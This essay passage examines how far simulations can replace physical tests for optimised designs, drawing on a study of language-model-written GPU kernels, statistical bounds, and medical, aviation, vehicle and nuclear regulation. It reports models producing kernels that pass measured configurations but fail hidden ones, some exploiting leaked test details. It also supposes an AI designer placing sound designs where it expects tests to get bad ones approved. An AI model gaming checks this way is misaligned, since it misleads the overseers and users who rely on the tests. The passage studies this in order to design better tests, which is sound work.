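Gallego also measured how often the winning designs from a search fail under conditions the search didn't measure. Three language models (Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) rewrote kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor, for 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography. In each round, a model proposed a new version and a program timed it in a few configurations, such as particular grid sizes. The search kept the new version if the combined score improved. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the winner in one configuration that the search hadn't measured.

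Of 65 searches, 53 produced a kernel at least 5% faster than the original in the measured configurations. In the hidden configuration, 16 of those 53 (30%) either gained less than 5% or gave wrong answers. The table shows five of them, with speeds relative to the original kernel.

| Task and model | Measured | Hidden | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step of a cryptographic proof, Opus 4.7 | 8.14× | 0.90× | Fast route only for the measured setting |
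| Fourier transform, GPT-5.5 | 2.95× | 0.23× | Fast route only for the measured size |
| Special multiplication, Opus 4.7 | 2.10× | 0.34× | New routine overloads the processor in the hidden mode |
| Another cryptographic proof, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5× | Wrong answers | Wrong constant in code that the search never ran |
| Number transform, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.40× | 1.01× | Memory speed left no room for a gain |

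Gallego considers two of the 16 failures harmless because, as in the last row, the hardware was already at its limit. That leaves 14 of 53, or 26%. But the count excludes some failures, because three task descriptions accidentally named the hidden configuration and some models wrote code specifically for it, which passed. When Gallego removed that information and repeated the search, GPT-5.5's kernel for one of these tasks ran at 0.68 times the original speed in the hidden configuration, down from 2.31 times.

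Gallego's study used a single chip and mostly one search per task and model. Even if the 53 results are independent, the 95% range for the failure rate is about 20% to 43%. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes a GPT-5.5 kernel that runs 2.2 times as fast as the standard version, partly because it assumes 64 channels of data. The paper argues that testing this kernel on other shapes would measure robustness instead of the quality of the optimisation. That objection to tests like Gallego's is fair if the user will only ever have 64 channels, but Gallego explicitly asked for code that would work in general.

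The 30% figure can't be used to estimate the failure rate of brackets or molecules. The kernels ran on real hardware, not in a simulator. Unlike a bracket, a kernel can also check which configuration it is running in and switch routes. But the multiplication routine in the table contained no such check, and Opus 4.7 never mentioned the hidden mode in its reasoning. The routine failed because the search had never measured that mode, and the part described earlier, which resonates between two simulated frequencies, would fail for the same reason.

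Hidden physical tests should therefore vary the conditions and use values that a designer wouldn't guess. Two of Gallego's tests worked because the hidden grid sizes, 192 and 1,536, weren't powers of two. For the vibrating part, a test might use 43 cycles per second instead of 40 or 50. Testing on different equipment also helps. *KernelBenchX* (2026) compared correct kernels on several graphics processors, and the typical kernel's speedup was 2.15 times as large on its best processor as on its worst.

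### What a run of successes shows

If none of n builds fails, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This assumes that each build fails independently with the same probability p. The chance of no failures is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, credit this "rule of three" to papers from 1981 and 1983.

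| Builds without a failure | 3/n | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

A single failure among 30 builds raises the bound on the failure rate to about 15%. The same rule can bound the success rate when every build fails. None of the first 15 robots in RoboBuilder crossed, which put the share of working designs among those that passed that simulator below about 18%.

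Showing that a failure rate is low takes many builds. At RoboBuilder's pace of nearly two hours a robot, building 300 robots would take more than 500 hours, and showing a failure rate below one in a million would take three million builds. For rates that low, engineers have to rely on safety margins and on understanding how the object fails.

The bound applies only to the group from which the engineer drew the builds at random. Suppose 1,000 brackets pass in simulation, of which 300 are thick and fail 1% of the time, and 700 are thin and fail 40% of the time. An engineer who builds 30 thick ones because they look promising has a 74% chance of seeing no failures. If none fail, the engineer who applies the rule would put the failure rate below 10%, but the rate for the whole group is about 28%.

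The builds must also be independent. Testing thirty copies of one bracket shows how reliably the factory can make that bracket, but it reveals very little about the other 999 designs. Even different brackets may all fail for the same reason if they are made from one bad batch of metal.

### Correcting many simulations with a few builds

A few builds can also correct the simulated results for a whole group of designs:

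estimated real performance = mean simulated score of all designs + mean (real − simulated) over those built.

Suppose 1,000 designs have an average simulated score of 0.80. An engineer builds 40 of them at random, and these average 0.76 in simulation and 0.60 in real tests. The correction is the difference, −0.16, so the estimate for all 1,000 is 0.64. The real tests alone would have given 0.60. The corrected estimate is higher because the 40 designs scored slightly lower in simulation than the full set.

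The correction saves tests if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. If the real scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the differences have one of 0.15, the 40 builds give as precise an estimate as about 71 would without the simulator. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.25, the 40 builds are only as good as about 26, and the engineer would do better to ignore the simulator. When real and simulated scores are equally spread out, the correction saves tests only if their correlation exceeds 0.5.

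A simulator that gives only a pass or fail doesn't reduce the number of physical tests needed to estimate a false-pass rate. Every passing design has a simulated score of 1, so the formula gives 1 + (mean real score − 1), which is just the mean real score. The simulator can reduce the number of tests only if its output also indicates which passing designs are more likely to pass the physical test.

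Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used this formula in a method called SureSim. They tested a robot arm that had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and measured how well it handled other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For each estimate, they drew 60 of about 120 real objects at random and added up to 700 simulated ones. The correlation was 0.72, and the method reduced the number of physical trials needed by more than 25%. With a second controller, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. When they left out the hardest of the four starting positions, the correlation fell to about zero and the method no longer reduced the number of trials needed.

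Adding simulations eventually stops helping, because the uncertainty in the correction depends on the number of physical builds. The method's guarantee also assumes that the simulated and real objects come from a single population, but they came from different collections. The formula estimates an average for the whole group, so it doesn't correct the top design's score, which selection has probably inflated by more than the average.

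### Betting on simulators

In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) try to use simulators that don't match reality closely. Before each real trial, a program combines the predictions of several simulators and bets imaginary money on whether the result will be above or below the running estimate. The bet is proportional to |m − τ|/v, where m is the combined prediction, τ the running estimate and v the predicted variance. Simulators that predict well gain influence over the combined prediction. The final estimate is an average of the real results weighted by the bets, so equal bets would give the ordinary average.

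If the trials are independent and equally noisy, no weights fixed in advance can beat the ordinary average. The method can do better only because its weights depend on earlier results. As the running estimate approaches the simulators' prediction, the bets shrink and later trials hardly change the estimate. This makes the estimate better if the prediction is good and worse if it is bad.

Mahboob and colleagues estimated a real robot arm's average placement error when it moved a bucket 102 mm, using 30 trials at a time. Most of their simulator banks gave more accurate estimates than the ordinary average, particularly in later trials, although the "simulators" were invented probability distributions that didn't model the robot. A bank skewed towards low values didn't help. The 90 runs were overlapping stretches of the same 119 trials, so they are much weaker evidence than 90 separate experiments.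 An "ideal" version of the method did best, but it used the true average, which the method is supposed to find.

Mahboob and colleagues also compared betting with their own version of SureSim on a walking humanoid robot, using another simulation in place of reality. When both methods had 50 simulator runs, betting was more accurate than the ordinary average and SureSim was less accurate. With thousands of extra runs, SureSim did about as well as betting. Someone deciding whether to approve a design will probably find SureSim more useful, since it gives a range with a guaranteed level of confidence, while betting gives only a single estimate. They also haven't proved how closely their practical version of betting approaches the ideal one.

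### Choosing what to build

SureSim needs a random sample, and so does the method in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which uses the same kind of correction for other robot tasks. But building randomly chosen designs isn't always the quickest way to find a fault.

| Designs to build | What the tests can show | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random passes | The false-pass rate for all passes | Rare faults |
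| Top-ranked | Whether the likely choices work; simulator exploitation | The false-pass rate of the rest |
| Those on which simulators disagree | Which simulator is wrong, and often why | Errors that the simulators share |
| Those farthest from the validation domain | Missing physics | Errors in more familiar designs |

An engineer can build a larger share of the designs she suspects will fail and still estimate the overall failure rate, as long as each design has a known chance of selection. Suppose two simulators disagree about 100 of 1,000 candidates. The engineer builds 20 of these at random, and 12 fail. She also builds 20 of the other 900 at random, and one fails. Each build from the first group represents 5 designs and each from the second represents 45, so the estimated number of bad designs is 12 × 5 + 1 × 45 = 105, or 10.5%. Dividing the 13 failures by the 40 builds would give 32.5%.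 The 10.5% estimate is rough, because the single failure in the second group accounts for 45 of the 105.

If an AI designer might be trying to get bad designs approved, the engineer should choose which designs to test at random, and only after the AI has submitted the whole batch. Otherwise the AI could put its sound designs where it expects the tests. A design whose failure could hurt someone needs its own test, whether or not it is selected, because a 10% failure rate among the other designs in the batch would not justify trusting it.

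### Corrections for new kinds of design

Builds can also be used to correct the simulator itself. In simplified form, the method that Kennedy and O'Hagan introduced in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001) treats each measurement as a sum:

measurement = simulated value(x, θ) + δ(x) + measurement error

Here x describes the design and θ stands for unknown constants, such as the stiffness of the metal. The term δ(x) is the model discrepancy, the error that remains even with the best values of θ. Kennedy and O'Hagan estimate it with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes similar designs have similar discrepancies.

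For the bracket, the discrepancy comes from the tilt at the bolts. Suppose the measured sag of 90, 100 and 110 mm brackets exceeds the formula's prediction by 0.49, 0.60 and 0.73 mm. For a 105 mm bracket, the method would add about 0.66 mm, which is correct. For a 200 mm bracket, the true discrepancy is 2.4 mm, but extending the trend in a straight line gives only 1.8 mm, and a standard Gaussian process's prediction returns towards zero so far from the data. Its error bars widen, but they may still be too narrow if the typical size of discrepancies was estimated from those three brackets.

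Leaving the discrepancy out is usually worse. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied a simple imaginary machine and found that ignoring the discrepancy can give biased and overconfident estimates. More measurements of the 100 mm bracket would only make the wrong stiffness look more certain. When they included the discrepancy, predictions were correct within the range of the data. But they recovered the true value of the machine's constant only when they also supplied realistic knowledge about the discrepancy. For the bracket, that knowledge might be that loose bolts always add to the sag.

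A correction fitted to old designs may therefore fail on an AI system's new ones, especially since the search will favour designs that the corrected simulator still overrates. The corrected average from the 40 builds may fail for the same reason if somebody applies it to next year's designs. Building a few designs from each new batch is the safest approach.

### Do experiments have special authority?

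Philosophers disagree about whether experiments have an authority that simulations lack. Mary Morgan argued in 2005 that they do, because an experiment usually studies the same kind of material as the thing scientists want to understand. A model can surprise its makers only with consequences of what they put into it, while an experiment can also produce results their theory doesn't explain.

Wendy Parker replied in 2009 that shared material matters only if it makes the two systems alike in the relevant respects. A good computer simulation will predict tomorrow's weather better than a laboratory tank of real air and water. Eric Winsberg argues that the two methods differ in why people trust them. People trust a simulation because they trust the principles behind its model, which they learned to trust through earlier experiments and observations. He concludes that experiments come first in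 this sense, though a particular simulation may be more reliable than a particular experiment.

For checking designs, Morgan's argument is strongest when the test uses the design itself under the conditions of use. A bracket prone to fatigue will crack on a real engine even if nobody has thought of fatigue. Parker's objection applies when the test differs from actual use. Schiaparelli's cancelled drop test, for example, would have used a real parachute at too low a speed. Similarly, an animal drug test uses living tissue, but the animal may break down the drug differently from a person.

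## When do regulators accept a computation in place of a test?

Regulators accept computations in place of some tests in medicine, aviation and a few other fields. They usually do so for a narrow question about a familiar kind of object, and only if measurements support the model. A new kind of object designed by an AI system may not meet these conditions, even if the simulation of it is accurate.

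Medical devices have the most explicit rules for deciding when a computation can replace a test. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for judging whether a simulation is trustworthy enough for a particular decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued similar guidance in 2023. The guidance isn't binding, and it covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms, not those learned purely from data.

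### Evidence in proportion to risk

*In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) explains the standard step by step. An applicant first states the question of interest, such as whether a hip implant will survive years of walking. The applicant then defines the context of use, which is what the simulation will contribute to the answer and what other evidence there will be.

Suppose a company makes the implant in ten sizes. It could simulate all ten, find the size with the highest stress, and test only that one on a machine that loads it millions of times. Or it could skip the machine and rely on the simulated stresses. Both plans address the same question, but the simulation has a different context of use in each. In the first plan, it only has to identify the weakest size, which it can do even if it understates every stress by 20%. In the second, the same error could result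 in a patient receiving an implant that breaks.

V&V 40 calls this difference model risk, which combines model influence (how much the decision depends on the simulation) with decision consequence (how much harm a wrong decision could do). Skipping the machine test increases model influence but doesn't change decision consequence.

The applicant then plans evidence in proportion to the risk. The standard lists thirteen credibility factors, which cover the code, the mesh, the inputs, the physical tests used for comparison and how closely those tests match the context of use. If the risk is low, the software vendor's quality records may be enough to show that the code works. If it is high, the applicant may have to run problems with known solutions and show that the error shrinks at the expected rate. Viceconti and colleagues add that a more complex model isn't necessarily more credible, because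 it usually needs more inputs, some of them poorly known.

The standard sets no numerical threshold for how much evidence is enough. This lets it cover very different devices, but it leaves a lot to the applicant's judgement.

### A spinal cage

*In silico medical device testing of anatomically and mechanically conforming patient-specific spinal fusion cages* (Smit, Aage and colleagues, 2024) applied V&V 40 to an implant that an optimiser had designed. Surgeons sometimes treat a damaged spine by removing a disc and placing a small cage between the two vertebrae, which then grow together. The main risk considered in the study is that the cage sinks into the bone.

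The optimiser starts from a CT scan of the patient. It divides a block containing the cage and the nearby bone into about 1.7 million cubes. It then searches for the cage that is stiffest under six everyday loads while keeping the bone from stretching by more than 0.73% under compression. One design takes 24 hours on 1,000 processor cores.

Smit and colleagues then checked the designs for seven patients in a second simulation, which used a different mesh, larger loads and bone that can deform permanently. They divided the strain at each point in the bone by a limit, 1.5% for stretching and 2% for squeezing, and took the highest result as the cage's score. A score above 1 means that some bone is overloaded. For a patient with a bone density of 0.25 grams per cubic centimetre, the trends in their results give these scores:

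| Cage | Score |
|---|---|
| Off the shelf | 14.8 |
| Shaped to fit the patient's bones | 3.8 |
| Shaped to fit and optimised | 2.0 |

Even the optimised cage overloads some bone by this measure, so the result supports a claim that it is better than the others, not that it is safe.

The question in the credibility assessment was whether the optimised cage reduces the risk of sinking compared with the other two. Smit and colleagues rated the model's influence as medium because a surgeon would also use other information. They rated the consequence of a wrong decision as low because the patient would at worst receive an off-the-shelf cage, the current standard treatment. Together these ratings gave a low model risk.

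The low consequence rating seems to overlook false passes. If the simulation wrongly favours the optimised cage, the surgeon will implant a device that may sink further than the standard one. Smit and colleagues mention that underestimated loads could produce an underperforming implant. A higher rating would have raised the model risk, and the same evidence might then have been too weak.

That evidence has some gaps. The mesh study used the fitted cage and bone of uniform stiffness, so it didn't test the optimised cage's thin internal struts. Earlier bench tests loaded cages without bone, although the score measures strain in bone. Smit and colleagues rated the relevance of the measured quantities as low and say future research should check whether the score predicts sinking in patients.

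They also varied the inputs for two of the patients:

| Change to the simulation | Largest change in score, patient 2 (fitted titanium cage) | Largest change in score, patient 6 (optimised plastic cage) |
|---|---|---|
| Load changed by 2.5% | 0.2% | 17.9% |
| Load changed by 25% | 1.5% | 76.5% |
| Different model of how bone deforms | 0.0% | 108% |

Smit and colleagues attribute the difference to patient 6's weaker bone, which was loaded beyond the point where it springs back. This is plausible, but the cages also differed in design and material, so the comparison can't rule out that optimisation made the result more sensitive. Running the same changes on both cages in patient 6 would help settle whether it did.

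Smit and colleagues judged the model credible enough for a low-risk use and said a regulatory filing would probably need more evidence. The study shows how the standard works, but no regulator approved the cage based on its results.

### Virtual patients with diabetes

In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal trials of insulin controllers. A controller reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and sets how much insulin a pump gives. Insulin delivered under the skin takes an hour or more to have its full effect, so a controller that keeps adding insulin until glucose falls can give a dangerous overdose.

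Researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova built the simulator. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2008 version as 13 differential equations with 26 adjustable parameters. Each of its 300 virtual patients has a different set of parameter values, drawn from a distribution that preserves the relationships between the parameters. The simulator also models the sensor's errors and the pump's behaviour. At each step, the controller receives a simulated reading and chooses a dose, and the equations determine the patient's resulting glucose level.

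This was a favourable case for simulation. Physiologists had studied glucose and insulin for decades, and the model drew on detailed measurements of how people absorb and use the glucose in a meal. The virtual patients included children, adolescents and adults, a range that a few diabetic dogs or pigs can't represent. Simulation was also followed by a closely supervised human trial in which doctors could stop the controller.

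The simulator was still imperfect when regulators accepted it. Its developers revised it in 2013, partly to improve how it represented low glucose, which is the main danger of too much insulin. A controller that passed in 2008 had therefore been tested on a version with this weakness, and human trials were still necessary.

### Simulated trials and real trials

An in-silico clinical trial tests a device on a group of virtual patients. Such a trial is hardest to trust when it has to predict a medical outcome. Aycock, Battisti and colleagues (2024), in *Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials*, point out that simulations usually calculate quantities such as stress or flow, while real trials count events such as deaths and hospital stays. Someone has to establish the link between the two with clinical data, and often nobody has. An error in any part of the trial, including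 the model of how a surgeon places the device, can make the result unreliable.

Simulation is easier to justify when it directly calculates the quantity that matters. A metal implant can heat up in an MRI scanner, but doctors can't measure the temperature throughout a patient's body to find the hottest spot. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe an approach in an international standard that calculates the heating in 15 virtual bodies based on data from 12 people. The equations for electromagnetic fields are well established, and laboratories can measure the heating of the same implant in a tank of gel.

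VICTRE, a trial simulated by FDA researchers, can be compared directly with a real trial. It compared ordinary digital mammography with tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles, in 2,986 virtual patients. A program read the images in place of radiologists, and the trial measured the chance that it would rate an image with a lesion as more suspicious than one without.

In the results published in 2018, tomosynthesis improved this chance for solid masses by about 9 percentage points in the simulated trial and 6.5 points in the real one. For calcifications (tiny mineral deposits), the simulated trial showed a gain of almost 3 points, while the real trial showed a loss of almost 5. The real figure was uncertain enough that there may have been no true difference. The simulation did well on masses, but the real trial doesn't support its result for calcifications, and a regulator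 with only the simulated trial wouldn't have known which result to doubt.

FD-PASS, a simulated trial of stents that divert blood away from a bulge in a brain artery, reported success rates close to those of three real trials. It counted a treatment as successful if the simulated flow in the bulge fell by more than 35%. But the real trials' results were already public, so the match was weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would have been.

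Some simulations have become medical products themselves. HeartFlow's software uses a patient's CT scan to calculate how narrowed arteries affect blood flow, and the FDA has approved it for clinical use. But most computer models of human disease and treatment have not left academic research, according to *The computational model lifecycle* (Bridio, Deceuninck and colleagues, 2025).

### Drugs and animal tests

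Computation is much more common in drug applications, though usually for questions about dose. *Scientific and regulatory evaluation of mechanistic in silico drug and disease models* (Musuamba, Skottheim Rusten and colleagues, 2021) reports that almost all regulatory submissions for drugs now include some modelling. Modelling can even be the main evidence, for instance when a company wants to extend the use of an adult drug to children.

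A simple version of that calculation assumes that the body's ability to remove a drug grows with weight to the power 0.75. A 20 kg child would then need about 39% of a 70 kg adult's dose, instead of the 29% obtained by scaling the dose in direct proportion to weight. Researchers can use this rule because they have already given the drug to many adults and other drugs have followed the same pattern. The rule is less reliable for newborns, whose livers and kidneys are still developing.

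Some drugs delay the heart's electrical recovery after each beat by blocking a potassium channel called hERG, and this delay can trigger a fatal heart rhythm. But testing hERG alone also flags drugs such as verapamil, which blocks the channel but rarely causes this rhythm because it blocks calcium channels too. In 2013 an international initiative called CiPA, which the FDA co-sponsored, proposed measuring a drug's effect on several human ion channels in the laboratory and entering the results into a computer model of a human heart cell.

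The CiPA researchers used 28 drugs whose risk doctors already knew from experience. They developed the risk measure on 12 and tested it on the other 16. Researchers still have to measure a new drug's effect on individual channels, so the computation replaces only the step from those channels to the whole cell. International guidance from 2022 allows such models as one part of a safety assessment.

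The same logic has spread to drug modelling in general. Musuamba and colleagues adapted V&V 40 for it. In M15, a draft guideline released in November 2024, the international body ICH also asks for the question of interest, the context of use, the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision.

In December 2022 the US Congress also removed the requirement for animal tests before human trials of a drug, and allowed companies to use alternatives such as cell tests and computer models. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out many animal tests, starting with monoclonal antibodies (proteins that bind to one specific target). These changes let companies submit computational evidence, but they don't make toxicity easier to simulate.

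### Aircraft structures and seats

Under section 25.307 of the US federal rules for large aeroplanes, a manufacturer may use structural analysis to show that a structure is strong enough only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. Otherwise the manufacturer has to test the structure at loads high enough to confirm how it behaves. This condition bears directly on novel designs, which may lack that experience.

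The rule concerns the structure, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI system designed it. An AI-designed bracket made of ordinary aluminium plate could qualify for analysis because engineers have decades of experience with such brackets. A printed lattice of thin, curved struts probably couldn't, even if the same finite-element program calculated the stresses in both.

A successful test adds to the experience that later applicants can use. This works well when each new aircraft resembles the last, but an AI system can propose hundreds of dissimilar structures in a day. Each unfamiliar type of structure would need its own tests, so approval costs may not fall as much as simulation costs.

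The crash rules for seats are more specific. A new type of seat must pass dynamic tests, or the manufacturer must use an analysis based on dynamic tests of a similar seat. In the forward test, a sled carrying the seat and a dummy changes speed by at least 13.4 metres per second, with a peak deceleration of at least 16 times gravity. A manufacturer that has tested one version of a seat can use the analysis option to seek approval for another version, such as one with a different armrest.

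Even for similar seats, some results are more sensitive to error than others. The rules limit a measure of head injury to 1,000, and this measure depends on the average acceleration of the head over a short interval, raised to the power 2.5 and multiplied by the length of the interval. If the real acceleration is 10% higher than the simulated value, the real injury score is about 27% higher. A seat with a simulated score of 850 would have a real score of about 1,080 and fail.

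### Printed metal

The rules for materials are stricter than those for structures. *Computational Materials for Qualification and Certification (CM4QC) Strategy Document* (Glaessgen, Gorelik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts only test data under its rules on airframe materials and manufacturing. Its fatigue rules also allow analysis supported by tests, but they usually don't specify how much testing that requires. The report comes from an expert group convened by people at NASA and the FAA, and it doesn't set policy for either agency.

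These tests are expensive because the statistics require many specimens. For parts whose failure would be serious, designers commonly use a strength that at least 99% of the material exceeds, with 95% confidence. If they assume nothing about how strength varies, they need 299 specimens and have to use the strength of the weakest. This follows from the rule of three, since 3/299 is about 1%. They can test fewer if they know the shape of the distribution.

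Printed metal makes this worse because its properties depend on the printing process. A laser melts the powder layer by layer, and the metal can differ between machines and even between locations in the same part. Current standards fix the machine, material and settings, so changing any of them can lead to months of requalification. According to the trade publication 3D Printing Industry, producing the data for one combination of material and process costs more than $1 million and takes 18 months or longer.

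Glaessgen and colleagues want simulation to make such testing more efficient, not to replace it. A model of the printing process could show where a part is likely to be weakest, so that engineers take specimens there. Engineers could also use it to study extreme settings that would take too many physical builds to cover. Some of the test budget would move from measuring strength directly to calibrating and validating the models.

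They also point out that a physical test can be unrepresentative. Engineers often print small test pieces beside a part and break those instead of the part. If the part cooled at a different rate from the test pieces, its strength may differ from theirs. A validated simulation could help engineers design test pieces that match the part more closely.

The report introduces a Simulation Maturity Level, a framework for judging how far to trust a model in a given application. Besides verification and validation, it covers the model's range of applicability, its supporting data, its uncertainty, the risk to performance and the quality of the documentation. According to 3D Printing Industry, some tools for calculating the residual stresses from printing are mature enough for industrial use, but tools that predict fatigue life from first principles still need significant development. Simulation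 may therefore reliably predict how an AI-designed printed bracket will warp, but not when it will crack from fatigue.

### Automated vehicles

Developers of automated vehicles can't drive through every dangerous situation on real roads, so regulators expect them to use simulation. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible. The assessment covers capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. The simulated results supplement tests on tracks and public roads.

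Newer United Nations rules, Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, take a similar approach. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that the rules require evidence from a combination of virtual, track and real-world tests, and that manufacturers must show each test environment is credible.

In November 2026, the same article announced ISO/PAS 34506, a standard for meeting this requirement. It covers the simulation environment's performance, development and use. A manufacturer can use the standard to support an application under Regulation No. 185, but it doesn't replace the regulation's requirements.

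ISO's *Road vehicles* (2026) covers both open-loop and closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, the driving software receives inputs such as recorded camera images, and its decisions don't change what comes next. In a closed-loop test, the software's decisions affect its later inputs, so if it brakes late, the simulated car gets closer to the obstacle. Closed-loop tests are more realistic, but small errors in the simulation can build up.

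The standard doesn't cover assessing individual simulation models, although an error in one of them can determine the result. For example, a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stopped lorry. Its software takes half a second to react, then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so the car needs about 43 metres to stop. If the simulated camera detects the lorry at 45 metres but the real camera detects it only at 35 metres, the simulated car stops just in time, while the real car hits the lorry at 10 metres per second. The manufacturer would need separate measurements of the real camera to find this error.

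### Nuclear weapons without explosive tests

The United States stopped explosive testing of nuclear weapons in September 1992, after more than 1,000 tests. Since the mid-1990s, the directors of its three weapons laboratories have had to assess every year whether the existing weapons are still safe and reliable. They rely on computer simulation, but also on records of the old tests, laboratory experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and inspections of disassembled weapons for signs of ageing.

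The laboratories compare a margin M with its uncertainty U. Suppose a component must deliver at least 100 units of some quantity, and the simulation predicts 130, give or take 15. The margin is 30, so M/U is 2. If ageing reduces the prediction to 120 and raises the uncertainty to 25, M/U falls to 0.8. The best estimate would still meet the requirement, but the laboratory could no longer be confident that the component would.

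This is probably the most serious decision that any government bases on simulation without a full test. But the directors mostly judge weapons whose designs engineers tested before 1992, so the simulation only has to predict the effects of age and replaced parts. The estimate of the uncertainty U is also only as good as the laboratories' knowledge of what could go wrong.

The old tests matter even in choosing a new warhead. In 2007 the government chose between two designs for a replacement warhead that it hoped to certify without an explosive test. It selected Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's design, largely because that design was closer to weapons with a test record. Congress cut off the money before anyone built it.

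### What the accepted cases have in common

| Case | What the computation settles | Physical evidence behind it | What people still test or inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin controllers | Whether a controller is safe enough to try on people | Measurements of glucose and insulin in people | Supervised human trials |
| Heart-rhythm risk | How effects on several channels combine | Drugs with known clinical risk | Each new drug's effect on the channels |
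| Aircraft seats | Whether a variant would pass a crash test | Crash tests of a similar seat | New types of seat |
| Automated vehicles | Behaviour in situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage | Track and road data | The vehicle, on tracks and roads |
| Nuclear weapons | Whether a known design still works | More than 1,000 explosive tests | Parts and materials, in the laboratory |

In each case, regulators use the computation to answer a narrow question. They use the diabetes simulator to decide whether a human trial may begin, which is much easier than deciding whether the controller should go on sale. The object being simulated also belongs to a class that people have measured before, although automated vehicles meet this condition less fully because they can always encounter a new situation on the road.

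In these cases, someone is also accountable for the evidence. A manufacturer has to submit it and can lose its approval or face lawsuits if it is misleading. The directors of the weapons laboratories sign their assessments. The accountable party therefore has a reason to look for errors in the simulation. An AI system can't currently be held accountable in this way, so a person or company would have to answer for the designs it produces. That will be harder if nobody at the company understands why a design works.

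These are mostly cases that regulators accepted, so they are weak evidence of how often regulators refuse a simulation or how often an accepted one is wrong. Regulators may also have accepted simulation where testing was impossible rather than where simulation was best. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons for political reasons, not because its simulations had become accurate enough, and then spent heavily to make them good enough to manage without new tests.

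### Designs optimised against the submitted model

A design search tends to favour designs whose performance its simulator overestimates. A regulator should therefore want to know whether the applicant used the submitted model to choose the design. None of V&V 40's thirteen factors covers this, and disclosing it doesn't seem to be an established requirement in the other fields either. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI models that supply evidence about drugs uses similar steps to V&V 40, but it concerns whether the AI model's output is credible, rather than what happens when an AI system designs something to pass an ordinary simulation.

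Optimisation can undermine even a low-risk use of simulation. In the earlier example, a company used calculated stresses to choose which size of hip implant to test. Suppose the calculated stresses in three of the sizes are 200, 240 and 300 MPa, and each may be wrong by up to 5%. The third size is clearly the weakest. But suppose an optimiser then removes metal from each size until its calculated stress is 300 MPa. The true stresses may lie between 285 and 315 MPa, so the company can no longer tell from the simulation which size is weakest. It might test the strongest size and approve another whose stress is about 10% higher and whose fatigue life could be roughly a quarter shorter.

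The model's accuracy hasn't changed, so it passes the same validation tests in both situations. A 5% error was harmless because of the differences between the sizes, and the optimiser has removed those differences.

V&V 40 could address this problem under applicability, which already requires the applicant to show that the validation tests are relevant to the context of use. If a search produced the design, the physical tests should include designs from the same search. Smit and colleagues partly met a related need by checking their cages in a second simulation. But the optimiser had limited strain in the bone, and the second simulation scored the same quantity using the same CT scans. An error in estimating the bone's stiffness from the scans could therefore affect both steps and go undetected.

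A regulator could also ask how many designs the search tried, whether the optimiser had access to the model used for the final check, and how much the result changes under slightly different loads. The applicant already has the answers to the first two questions, and answering the third takes only a few more simulations. If the applicant can't show that the checking model was independent of the search, the regulator could require a physical test, as the aviation rule does for unfamiliar structures.
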